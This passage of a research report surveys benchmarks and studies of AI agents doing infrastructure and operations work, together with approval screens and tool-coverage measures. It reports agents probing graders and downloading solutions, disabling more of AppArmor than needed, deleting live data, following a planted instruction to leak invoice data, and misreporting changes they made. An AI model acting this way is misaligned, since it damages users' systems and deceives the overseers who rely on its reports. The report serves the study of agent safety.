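A person who knows what the user wanted can refuse an action that every rule permits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The rules permit both the tool and the recipient. A reviewer who knows what the file contains would refuse the request, but seeing only the filename would give them no reason to.

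Many approvals involve even less scrutiny. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

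Hossain and colleagues measured how much approvers benefit from better information. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
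| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving them more facts accounted for most of the drop in unsafe approvals. Adding a statement of the consequences may have reduced them further, but after adjustment the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without the statement.

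The study is small and exploratory, and real reviewers may do worse. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert, while an operations engineer might see only harmless requests all week. Reviewing a hundred requests at 33 seconds each would also take nearly an hour.

The consequence statements in the study were accurate. In real use, software would have to work out each consequence, and a reviewer couldn't consider any that it missed. In a separate test, the monitor designed for this detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

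Even a fully informed reviewer can't account for changes made after the decision. The design therefore requires another check if the request's arguments change after review. That would not be enough for the GitHub merge, because a new commit changes the code to be merged without changing the pull request number.

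## Tests that give agents operations work

Tokens, policies and approval screens limit what an agent can do, but a team also needs to know how the agent behaves within those limits. Researchers study this by giving agents broken or untidy systems to work on and examining what the agents do.

### How a test is built

The tester first sets up an environment and puts a fault in it. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used containers for some tasks, virtual machines for others, and real servers where the task required them, since a container can't imitate a machine that has lost power. It rebuilt the environment before every attempt so that damage from one attempt couldn't affect the next.

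The agent then gets a task in ordinary language, without the scoring rules or a description of the fault. Its permissions determine which effects it can cause during the test. In InfraBench, agents have full administrator rights and nobody approves their commands, so the results show what agents choose to do without the controls a careful team would add.

When the agent stops or runs out of time, the tester can score the state of the system, the agent's actions, or both. Comparing the state before and after shows what changed, but only in the places the tester checks. Reviewing the actions can reveal a dangerous command that happened to do no damage, but a reviewer may overlook a harmful command that looks routine.

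An agent can complete a task and still cause damage that goes unnoticed, because the success check usually covers only what the agent had to fix. An agent that frees disk space by deleting a database's backup can pass, since the disk has room and the database still works. Some runs in the SABench office tasks, and probably some in the DBA-Bench database repairs, met their goal but also broke a rule.

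### Three rates from ten runs

Suppose a tester runs the disk-space task ten times, each time in a fresh environment with a working cloud token and some expendable volumes. The agent is allowed to delete old logs, but the task doesn't require any other change.

| What the agent did | Runs | Freed the space | Made an unintended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed old logs only | 5 | Yes | No |
| Removed old logs and deleted a volume | 2 | Yes | Yes |
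| Deleted a volume, which freed no space on the server | 1 | No | Yes |
| Asked a question or gave up, changing nothing | 2 | No | No |

Three rates describe these runs:

- The success rate is the share of runs that reach the goal: 7 of 10, or 70%.
- The rate of unintended change is the share of runs that change something the task didn't call for: 3 of 10, or 30%.
- The rate of safe completion is the share of runs that reach the goal without any unintended change: 5 of 10, or 50%.

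The other two rates are not enough to calculate the rate of safe completion. It would be 40% if all three runs with unintended changes had also freed the space, and 70% if none of them had.

The rates also depend on which runs the tester counts. Leaving out the two runs in which the agent changed nothing raises the rate of unintended change from 30% to 38%. The 30% rate measures how often delegating the task leads to an unwanted change, while the 38% rate measures how often the agent oversteps when it changes anything at all. An agent that never did anything would have a 0% rate of unintended change, so that rate means little without the rate of safe completion.

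### Repair scores

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on repairing live Kubernetes clusters that run realistic applications with simulated users. The 90 problems include wrong network settings, failing disks, and overloads that continue after their cause has gone. The agent can run any command in `kubectl`, Kubernetes' command-line tool. It submits a diagnosis, which a language model scores, and then tries to repair the cluster. A program checks whether the fault has gone and the system is healthy, using measures such as the share of user requests that succeed.

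| Agent | Model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

Stratus is an operations agent that some of the same researchers helped build. The figures come from three runs per problem without unrelated disturbances. When Clark and colleagues added disturbances, such as brief network delays, every pairing diagnosed fewer problems correctly. Agents also did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that older benchmarks lack. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28.2% of runs on these problems, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from older benchmarks.

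Agents often repaired a cluster despite misdiagnosing the failure. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fixed 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. It averaged 3.8 attempts on these, compared with 1.9 when its diagnosis was correct. In production, each failed attempt would be another change to a live cluster. Stratus can undo a failed repair before trying again, which limits the harm.

SREGym measures success, time and computing cost, but not how often agents make unintended changes. Its health check would probably catch an agent that fixed one service by breaking another, but it might miss a deleted backup.

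A weak check can accept a repair that fixes nothing. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an older benchmark, a script that keeps restarting pods can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without removing the defect.

InfraBench has 12 tasks, including restoring power to a server, removing a crashed database node and setting up a storage cluster. Gao and colleagues gave each of 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at every task, usually with a 30-minute limit. Most tasks allow partial credit, with each attempt scored by the weighted share of checks it passes. The last two columns below cover a separate review of the agents' commands.

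| Model | Agent | Mean score | Perfect attempts, of 36 | Attempts with command logs | Flagged commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 89.2% | 28 | 36 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Cursor CLI | 84.3% | 27 | 36 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 83.1% | 26 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Qoder CLI | 81.4% | 25 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 80.2% | 23 | 36 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Qoder CLI | 77.3% | 24 | 36 | 0 |
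| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 77.2% | 23 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini CLI | 75.5% | 24 | 36 | 2 |
| GLM 5.2 | Qoder CLI | 74.0% | 22 | 17 | 0 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor CLI | 72.6% | 21 | 36 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 72.1% | 23 | 16 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini CLI | 70.9% | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Qoder CLI | 68.9% | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | 60.6% | 17 | 36 | 5 |
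| MiMo V2.5 | OpenCode | 53.0% | 14 | 34 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 52.6% | 13 | 34 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini CLI | 46.1% | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenCode | 45.5% | 13 | 36 | 4 |

Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last (for example, through a restart), and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. The clean-up figure comes from only two tasks. One recreates an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity no longer matched the central registry. Agents often restored access to the data but passed only one of 54 checks on closing the incident record.

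Some agents fixed the registry problem but made a healthy server unreachable in the process, and they still earned credit for the fix. A high mean score can therefore include attempts that did damage. The number of perfect attempts better indicates how often a team could accept the agent's work without correcting it.

### What a review of commands can miss

Gao and colleagues had command logs for 515 of the 648 attempts. A language model reviewed suspicious commands against a list of seven dangers, including destructive file operations and network disruption. Of the 16,511 recorded commands, 27 were flagged, and these came from 16 attempts.

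| Kind of finding | Commands | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the evaluator | 22 | Eight models, most often DeepSeek V4 Flash (5) |
| Destructive file operation | 3 | Gemini 3.6 Flash (2), Grok 4.5 (1) |
| Bypassing a safeguard | 2 | Claude Opus 4.8 (1), Composer 2.5 (1) |

The destructive operations included deleting a live copy of a database's data and wiping a database node to force it to rejoin its cluster. In the bypasses, the agents disabled far more of AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts what programs may do, than the one rule set causing the problem.

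Some agents probed the evaluator, meaning they looked for the tests or the answers. Most of their probing commands listed or copied the grading files, but one agent ran the grading script and read its scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Probing doesn't harm the system under repair, but it makes the scores less trustworthy. Gao and colleagues kept the affected scores and disclosed the problem.

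Only 0.16% of commands were flagged, but Gao and colleagues warn that the absence of a flag doesn't show that an agent was safe. They kept the positive findings but no complete record of what the reviewer had examined and cleared. Many logs are also missing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, has no flags, but only one of its 36 attempts has a log.

The benchmark's failure analysis shows how much such a review can overlook. In one task, the agent has to recover a database whose most recent changes are in a separate log file. Opening the database can discard that log. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once, but the review flagged only three destructive file operations in the whole benchmark. The reviewer probably didn't see the danger in opening a database to find out what was wrong with it.

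### Instructions that leave out the target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests how agents handle requests like "delete the old one", which an engineer might give a colleague, relying on them to know which one or to ask. Its 69 tasks come from DevOps, the combined work of developing and operating software, and include deleting a crashed pod, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

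For each task, Ji and colleagues kept the environment, the tools and the correct action the same and changed only the instruction. They varied it in three ways:

| What varied | Levels | Safest version | Most demanding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended action | 4 | States exactly what to do | Omits context and hints at production |
| The target | 4 | Names one object | Uses a phrase that fits several objects |
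| The reach of a mistake | 2 | A contained, low-impact system | A shared or production system |

All combinations of these levels gave 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in total. The agents ran without asking for approval. A program checked each run's commands and compared the state before and after to find two kinds of boundary violation, both of which could occur in the same run. An agent acted on the wrong target if it changed any object other than the intended one. It exceeded its scope if it did something broader or more destructive than the task needed. For example, an agent told to delete one crashed pod would act on the wrong target if it deleted the pod next to it, and would exceed its scope if it deleted every pod in the namespace.

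| Agent and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Asked a question | Crossed a boundary, among runs that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |

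Of all runs, 27.0–46.3% crossed a boundary. The range in the study's abstract is higher, 55.8–67.8%, because it covers only runs in which the agent acted.

DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most boundary violations because it acted in 83% of its runs. Haiku 4.5 acted in about half of its runs and so crossed fewer boundaries, but it was no more careful when it acted. Its main advantage was that it often asked a question. The agent program also affected how often a model asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode.

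Safe successes fell most when the instruction didn't specify a target. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the instruction named one object, compared with 8.6% when it was vaguest about the object. Agents usually picked a plausible candidate instead of asking. They were almost as likely to act when the same task was on a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it was on a contained one (65.5%). An engineer would probably want an agent to ask before acting in production, even if it guesses on a test server.

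How often agents exceeded their scope also depended on the type of system. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, but in at most 37.6% on tasks for other types of system. Changes to routing, quotas or alerts often go through settings that many services share, which makes it easier to affect services other than the intended one.

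Only one of the 32 versions of each task is fully explicit, so these rates describe agents working mostly from vague instructions and can't be used to estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Each task also has only one correct action, so an agent could lose credit for a reasonable alternative. The differences in results between clear and vague instructions are better evidence than the overall rates, and they suggest naming the exact object as a simple precaution.

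Naming the object wouldn't prevent every accident. Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case of an underspecified instruction, but the deletion was the agent's own idea.

### Shortcuts and wrong resources

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of choice more directly. It gives 13 models 716 tasks in software projects, each with its own files, settings and history. In 186 of the tasks, the request is reasonable and there is no attacker, but the agent can choose between a safe method and a risky one. For example, it might reset a whole database when a small change to its structure would be enough.

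Across the models, 68.3% of the runs on these tasks were harmful, compared with 70.1% on tasks that contained planted malicious instructions. The first figure excludes runs in which the agent failed or refused unnecessarily. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm considerably more often without an attacker (60.2%) than with one (43.7%), while GPT-5.4 had similar rates on both (60.6% and 64.0%). A model's resistance to planted instructions is therefore a poor guide to how safely it works when there is no attacker.

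Warnings in the project's files didn't help much. A further 241 tasks contain evidence that the request would be dangerous, such as a note in a README file. Agents still caused harm in 82.5% of the runs on these tasks, including 63.1% of runs with Opus 4.6 and 91.9% with DeepSeek-R1. A note telling agents to leave a database alone may therefore protect it much less than withholding the permissions needed to change it.

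Across all tasks, Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful runs, at 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. Opus 4.6 also had the highest rate of safe completion, at 31.0%. These figures need careful interpretation because Hu and colleagues designed every task to contain a hazard. They also count a run as harmful if the agent recommends an unsafe action or issues a command that matches a dangerous pattern, so some harmful runs may not have damaged anything. The comparison between tasks with and without an attacker is more informative than any single rate.

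Agents may also choose a suitable tool but use it on the wrong resource. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) created HarnessAudit, a set of 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, office work and software engineering. Each task lists the tools and resources the agents may use and includes decoys, such as a file that looks relevant but is off limits. The main results come from teams of agents that share a task. In the table, a score of 1 means the agents completed every checkpoint or stayed fully within their limits.

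| Model and product | Task completion | Staying within all limits | Staying within resource limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Agents were worse at staying within resource limits than at avoiding forbidden tools, which supports scoping tokens by resource as well as by operation.

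The configurations that completed more of the work tended to break more limits, partly because an agent that does more has more chances to overstep. GPT-5.4 took many more actions in Codex than in OpenClaw, and it completed more work and broke more limits. But Opus 4.6 completed more work and broke fewer limits in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, so a team doesn't always have to accept more violations to get more work done.

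These scores probably overstate the problem for an agent working alone. In a comparison, single agents scored 0.85 for staying within resource limits, while teams scored 0.63. Few of the tasks involve operations work, and HarnessAudit counts reading an off-limits record as a violation even though reading it changes nothing.

### Stopping before an irreversible action

An agent can notice a problem too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents stop when they should. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a reason not to proceed, such as missing information, a failed safety check or contradictory instructions. A model passes a pair only if it acts on the sound task and refuses or asks a question on the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

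The tasks cover general office and personal work and some file management. Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5%), closely followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%). On average, models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped.

Models were no better at stopping when the task would change something than when it only required a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Where an agent could discover the reason to stop only by using its tools, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the evidence.

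Some agents also misreported what they had done. In 10.1% of runs on tasks where the agent should have held back from making a change, GPT-5.1 made the change and then claimed it had not. GPT-5.2 did the same in 8.6% of runs. A tester who read only the final message would count these runs as successes.

GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. A tester who checked only the final state would miss these attempts because they left it unharmed.

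Over successive versions, Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in SABER and HarnessAudit are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so their successors could be safer or more dangerous than those results suggest.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. All the claims below are self-reported.

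In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead to dangerous commands. It found that its Codex models were more likely to try to destroy data when they came across a user's edits while working. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. It also added instructions to its command-line tool so that the model would discuss conflicting edits with the user before continuing. To measure whether these changes worked, OpenAI built a new test of destructive actions.

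OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also include sections on avoiding accidental destruction of data. The GPT-5.5 card has a separate section on asking users for confirmation when the model operates a computer. The training described in the GPT-5.3-Codex card addresses a common problem for programmers, but a model that has learned to preserve a user's edits may not have learned to leave an unfamiliar cloud volume alone.

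Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes reckless and destructive actions as "substantially reduced" compared with Opus 4.7. Its later card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more cautious, acknowledging that Mythos 5 sometimes still takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". These statements don't give a rate, so a team can't use them to estimate how often an agent would delete something it shouldn't.

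InfraBench covers two of these models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but its review of commands is too small and incomplete to confirm or contradict what Anthropic reports.

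## Which available effects the tests exercise

A good result on one of these tests covers only the actions the agent had a chance to take during the test. A team that wants to rely on the result has to compare those actions with everything its own agent could do in production. The simplest way to compare them is to count tools.

### Tool coverage

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents again after a change, gives this formula:

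tool coverage = tools the agent called at least once / tools available to it

If an agent has ten tools and calls three of them across all its tests, its tool coverage is 30%. The tests can't reveal any faults in the other seven.

The formula doesn't measure how the agent uses a tool, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, so deleting an empty test volume counts as much as deleting one full of customers' files. AgentAssay partly makes up for this with a second measure, boundary coverage, which is the share of extreme argument values, such as an empty list or a zero, that the tests have tried. A test that scaled a shop's checkout program to zero copies would raise it. But the most consequential value is often an ordinary one, such as "production" in an argument that selects the environment.

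The result also depends on what counts as a tool. The disk-space agent has only one, which runs commands on a server. A test in which the agent runs one command to list files would bring its tool coverage to 100%, even if nobody had tested whether the agent would use the backup token to delete a volume. For an agent like this, the team has to count operations instead of tools, and a full count requires knowing the agent's effective authority.

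A combined coverage score can hide a gap in tool coverage. AgentAssay takes the geometric mean of five coverage figures, for tools, decision paths, system states, boundaries and language models. If tool coverage were 30% and the other four figures were 100%, the overall score would be 79%.

### Six levels of evidence

Calling a tool is only one step towards testing its effects. The scale below is this report's own and uses a tool that deletes cloud volumes as an example.

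| Level | What the tester can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Listed | The agent has the tool | `delete_volume` is in the agent's list of tools |
| 2. Called | The agent calls it at least once | The agent tries to delete a volume that doesn't exist and gets an error |
| 3. Consequential arguments | The agent passes values that would matter in production | The agent names the production volume, but the tool is a dummy that always replies "deleted" |
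| 4. Harm possible | The call can damage something | The agent has a working token, and the volume holds data |
| 5. Effect checked | The tester compares the system before and after | The tester lists the account's volumes after the run |
| 6. Recovery tried | The tester attempts to undo the damage | The tester restores the volume and compares the files |

An effect counts as exercised from level 5 up if the task gives the agent some reason to make the call that causes it, even if the agent never makes that call. A test that only involves rearranging a calendar gives the agent no reason to delete anything, even if the agent's token allows deletion.

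A simulated system can reach levels 4 and 5 if it keeps records that the agent can damage, but the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the simulation matches the real system.

Level 6 can reverse a study's conclusion. The nine-engine database study would have counted Cassandra among the worst engines instead of the best if it had not included a recovery drill.

A test can use real tools without providing a high level of evidence. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) sets 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers, including ones for the database MongoDB, the chat service Slack, and GitHub. The servers offer 220 tools in total. For each task, the agent gets 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them. A language model scores each run by comparing the agent's final answer with a list of facts that a correct answer should contain.

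This scoring gives equal credit to different routes to the right answer, which suits a test of whether agents can find and combine tools. But an agent that deleted a record on the way to a correct answer would still pass, so MCP-Atlas scores can't provide evidence above level 4, even for tools that agents call hundreds of times.

### Weighting tools by authority

A team can give each tool a weight that reflects how much harm it could do:

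weighted coverage = total weight of the tools called / total weight of all the tools

Suppose an agent has ten tools. Seven only read data and have a weight of 1 each. The other three are destructive and have a weight of 10 each, so the total weight is 37. This example and its weights are invented for this report.

| Tools the tests call | Tool coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All seven read tools | 70% | 19% |
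| One destructive tool | 10% | 27% |
| All three destructive tools | 30% | 81% |

Tests that call only the read tools cover 70% of the tools but 19% of the weighted authority, which is less than a test of one destructive tool would cover.

The percentages depend on the weights. The read tools would account for 54% of the total if each destructive tool had a weight of 2, and about 2% if each had a weight of 100. Weighted coverage is therefore more useful for comparing two sets of tests on the same agent than as a target.

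Like the unweighted formula, the weighted formula also gives full credit for trivial calls, so a trivial call to a destructive tool earns all 10 points. The team can fix this by counting a destructive tool only when a test reaches level 5. Suppose the tests call all ten tools, but two of the three destructive ones are dummies that change nothing. Tool coverage is then 100%, but weighted coverage with this fix is 17 out of 37, or 46%.

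Published counts show a similar difference between reading and acting. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tools its automated security tests covered in two existing benchmarks. Across both benchmarks, the tests covered 60 of the 61 tools that retrieve information. They covered 25 of the 27 action tools, which change something, in AgentDojo, but only 27 of 63 in AgentDyn, which includes longer tasks on GitHub and in online shopping. The combined figure of 112 out of 151 tools (74%) hides the low coverage of AgentDyn's action tools.

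He and colleagues attribute AgentDyn's lower figure to actions that become possible only after several earlier steps. Destructive cloud operations can also depend on earlier steps. For example, deleting a protected database may require turning off its deletion protection first, so a short test may never reach the deletion.

### A simulated company with 18,505 tools

In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) simulated a software company in which the agent can use almost every operation of five services. For the three largest services, they turned each API operation into an MCP tool.

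| Service | What it does | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Cloud computing | 16,837 |
| GitLab | Code hosting | 1,085 |
| RocketChat | Chat | 520 |
| Plane | Project management | 52 |
| ownCloud | File storage | 11 |

Descriptions of 18,505 tools don't fit into a model's input, so the agent has a search function that returns five tools at a time unless the agent asks for more.

The tasks need very few of these tools. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues adapted 175 tasks from an older benchmark and selected a sufficient set of tools for each. These sets average 6.5 tools, and many tasks share tools, such as those for sending a chat message.

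Only 17 tasks concern Azure, which has 91% of the tools. Ten of them require one action on one resource, such as deleting a virtual machine. The other seven have a broader goal, such as repairing a web application, and the published solutions to three of these use five to seven tools each. GPT-5 averaged 9.7 tool calls on the simple tasks and 13.6 on the broader ones, or about 192 calls in all. Even if every call had used a different tool, GPT-5 would have called only about 1% of the Azure tools.

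The low figure is reasonable for a benchmark meant to test whether agents can pick the right tool from thousands, and most companies would never need most of Azure's operations. But an agent with a token for a whole Azure account can use all of them, and a good score on 17 tasks is evidence about only a tiny part of what it is authorized to do. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark omits many kinds of problem, including disaster recovery.

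The Azure tasks exercise real effects. In one task, the agent has to stop programs from logging in to a database with keys and switch them to role-based access. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both turned off key access and removed the stored keys, but neither changed the web application's code to use the new method, so the application stopped working. GPT-5 recommended the code change in its closing summary, as something to do later. Both models failed because the benchmark also requires a working application, though they would have passed a test that checked only whether key access was off.

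During the Azure tasks, GPT-5 also deleted a virtual machine by mistake. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues mention this briefly as an example of an irreversible action and don't report how often such mistakes occurred. They score the Azure tasks only on whether the agent completed them, so a mistaken deletion would presumably lower the score only if it made the task fail. Other unwanted changes may have gone unrecorded.

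The set-up is otherwise a good model for testing severe effects. A Terraform script creates the resources for each task and removes them afterwards, so the agent can destroy them without harming anybody. Running every task many times during development cost less than $1 in Azure credit, excluding model costs. Adding a comparison of the whole account before and after each run would also catch deletions the task didn't call for.

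### Testing the safety tests

Tests that call every tool can still miss a dangerous way of combining them. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, look for these gaps with a system called SafeAudit. It starts from an existing safety benchmark and works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the list of tools in one of the benchmark's environments. It proposes sequences of calls that a user might set off and works out how each could go wrong. For example, a search might return two matching contacts, and the agent might pick one without asking.
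2. The model turns each pattern into concrete test cases, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent. In the main experiment, 25 patterns with 20 cases each gave 500 cases per environment.
3. A language model writes a safety rule for each case in the original benchmark, such as a requirement to confirm the recipient of a payment. A program and human reviewers reduce these to a small set that still prevents all the original failures.
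4. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and discards each new case that the agent now handles safely.

The uncovered rate is the share of new cases that are still unsafe after the last rule is applied. If rules that prevent every failure in the benchmark don't prevent a new failure, Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmark didn't cover it.

In one such case, the user asks the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and to use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from another one, which may be malicious. It uses suitable tools in a sensible order, so counting the tools used would not reveal the error.

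Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to four environments from each of three benchmarks and concluded that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. But in the main experiment, which used three older and cheaper models, the uncovered share ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% and was below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations of model and environment. In a further test on five environments, the share was 6.6–13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8–46.4% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model.

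The uncovered rate is based on 500 cases generated by a language model, and Chen and colleagues describe the full range of unsafe situations as unbounded. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a benchmark covers 80% of what could go wrong. Some cases may also remain unsafe because the agent ignored a rule that did apply, which is a failure of the agent, not the benchmark. The rate also depends on which language model judges whether each run was safe. Replacing the judge with GPT-4.1 lowered the rate for one email environment from 56.4% to 45.8%.

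The 12 environments in the main experiment include email, travel, health and online shopping, but none covers administering cloud accounts, clusters or databases. The method requires little more than a list of tools and some example cases, so a team could adapt it to an operations agent. Such an agent might, for instance, delete the wrong one of two volumes with similar names.

### Inventories of authority

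All of these measures require a list of what the agent can do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard format for this list, based on the software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. The proposed format also records what each tool can change, what the agent's credentials give it access to, which actions need approval, and what the agent remembers and logs.

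Dutta and Moharir completed the form for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. Seven of the agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. They tested the form with 52 scenarios in 14 risk categories, including overprivileged cloud access and destructive tool misuse. The form had the fields a reviewer would need to notice every category that applied to an agent, while an ordinary software inventory had the fields for 10.5% of them. This result is modest because the form was designed to record these risks.

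Dutta and Moharir altered the completed forms in 33 ways, for example by adding a tool or removing an approval step, and a program that compares versions identified every alteration. A team could use such a comparison to find out when its tests have become outdated. For example, a coverage figure calculated before the agent received a new deletion tool no longer applies.

An inventory provides evidence only at level 1. It can record that the agent can delete volumes, but the team needs a behaviour test to find out when the agent would do so. Dutta and Moharir make the same distinction and warn that incomplete declarations can obscure risk. Before the incident, PocketOS believed that its token only managed web domains, so a declaration it filled in honestly would not have mentioned deleting volumes.

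Dutta and Moharir's scores also show why weights are hard to agree on. They rated the 13 agents with two formulas. The rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but only 46% of the agents fell in the same risk band under both formulas.

### Which tests reach which effects

The table below compares the twelve operations graded earlier, and a few others, with the tests discussed so far. The levels are this report's own interpretation of each test's published description.

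"Not searched" means none of these tests is known to exercise the effect and the table doesn't draw on a wider search. This is weaker than "none found", which would be the result of a search. Even a search that found nothing wouldn't prove no such test exists, because companies also run private tests.

| Effect | Tests that exercise it | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud: delete a virtual machine | Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | Effect checked |
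| Cloud: turn off key access to a database | Esfandiarpoor and colleagues | Effect checked |
| Cloud: delete a volume of customers' files | Not searched | |
| Cloud: create an administrator's access key | Not searched | |
| Cloud: turn off the account's audit log | Not searched | |
| Kubernetes: delete a pod | Ji and colleagues | Effect checked |
| Kubernetes: change how many copies of a program run | SREGym, if the agent chooses to | Checked only through the application's health |
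| Kubernetes: delete a namespace | SREGym, if the agent chooses to | Checked only through the application's health |
| Kubernetes: read a stored password | Not searched | |
| Database: drop a table or delete rows | Kaya and colleagues | Recovery tried |
| Database: overwrite one column in every row | Kaya and colleagues, by script | Recovery tried |
| Database: delete the nightly backups | Not searched | |
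| Messaging: delete a Kafka topic or its records | Kaya and colleagues | Effect checked |
| Messaging: shorten the time a broker keeps messages | Kaya and colleagues | Harm possible |
| Messaging: resend a day of order messages | Not searched | |
| Messaging: send one email | SABench; Li | Effect checked, in simulated services |
| Messaging: email every customer | Not searched | |

Some entries need qualifying. Agents in the nine-engine study often deleted a backup copy of the orders table, but that copy was inside the database they were working on. Deleting nightly backups kept in separate storage usually requires different credentials. An agent in the same study also shortened the retention period of a Kafka audit log, but much of the damage from such a change can occur after a short trial ends. SREGym's health check might miss the deletion of a namespace unrelated to the application under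 repair.

Seven of the twelve graded operations have no test in the table, including all three cloud operations. The seven include the only operations with the top grade for new authority or for lost recovery and records: creating an administrator's key, turning off the audit log and deleting the nightly backups. Until a team finds or builds tests for these operations, it has more reason to withhold permission for them than to rely on an agent's good scores on other tests.

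InfraBench isn't in the table because its agents have full administrator rights on the test machines. They can cause many more effects than the benchmark checks for, so listing them all would greatly exaggerate its coverage.

### Why severe effects go untested

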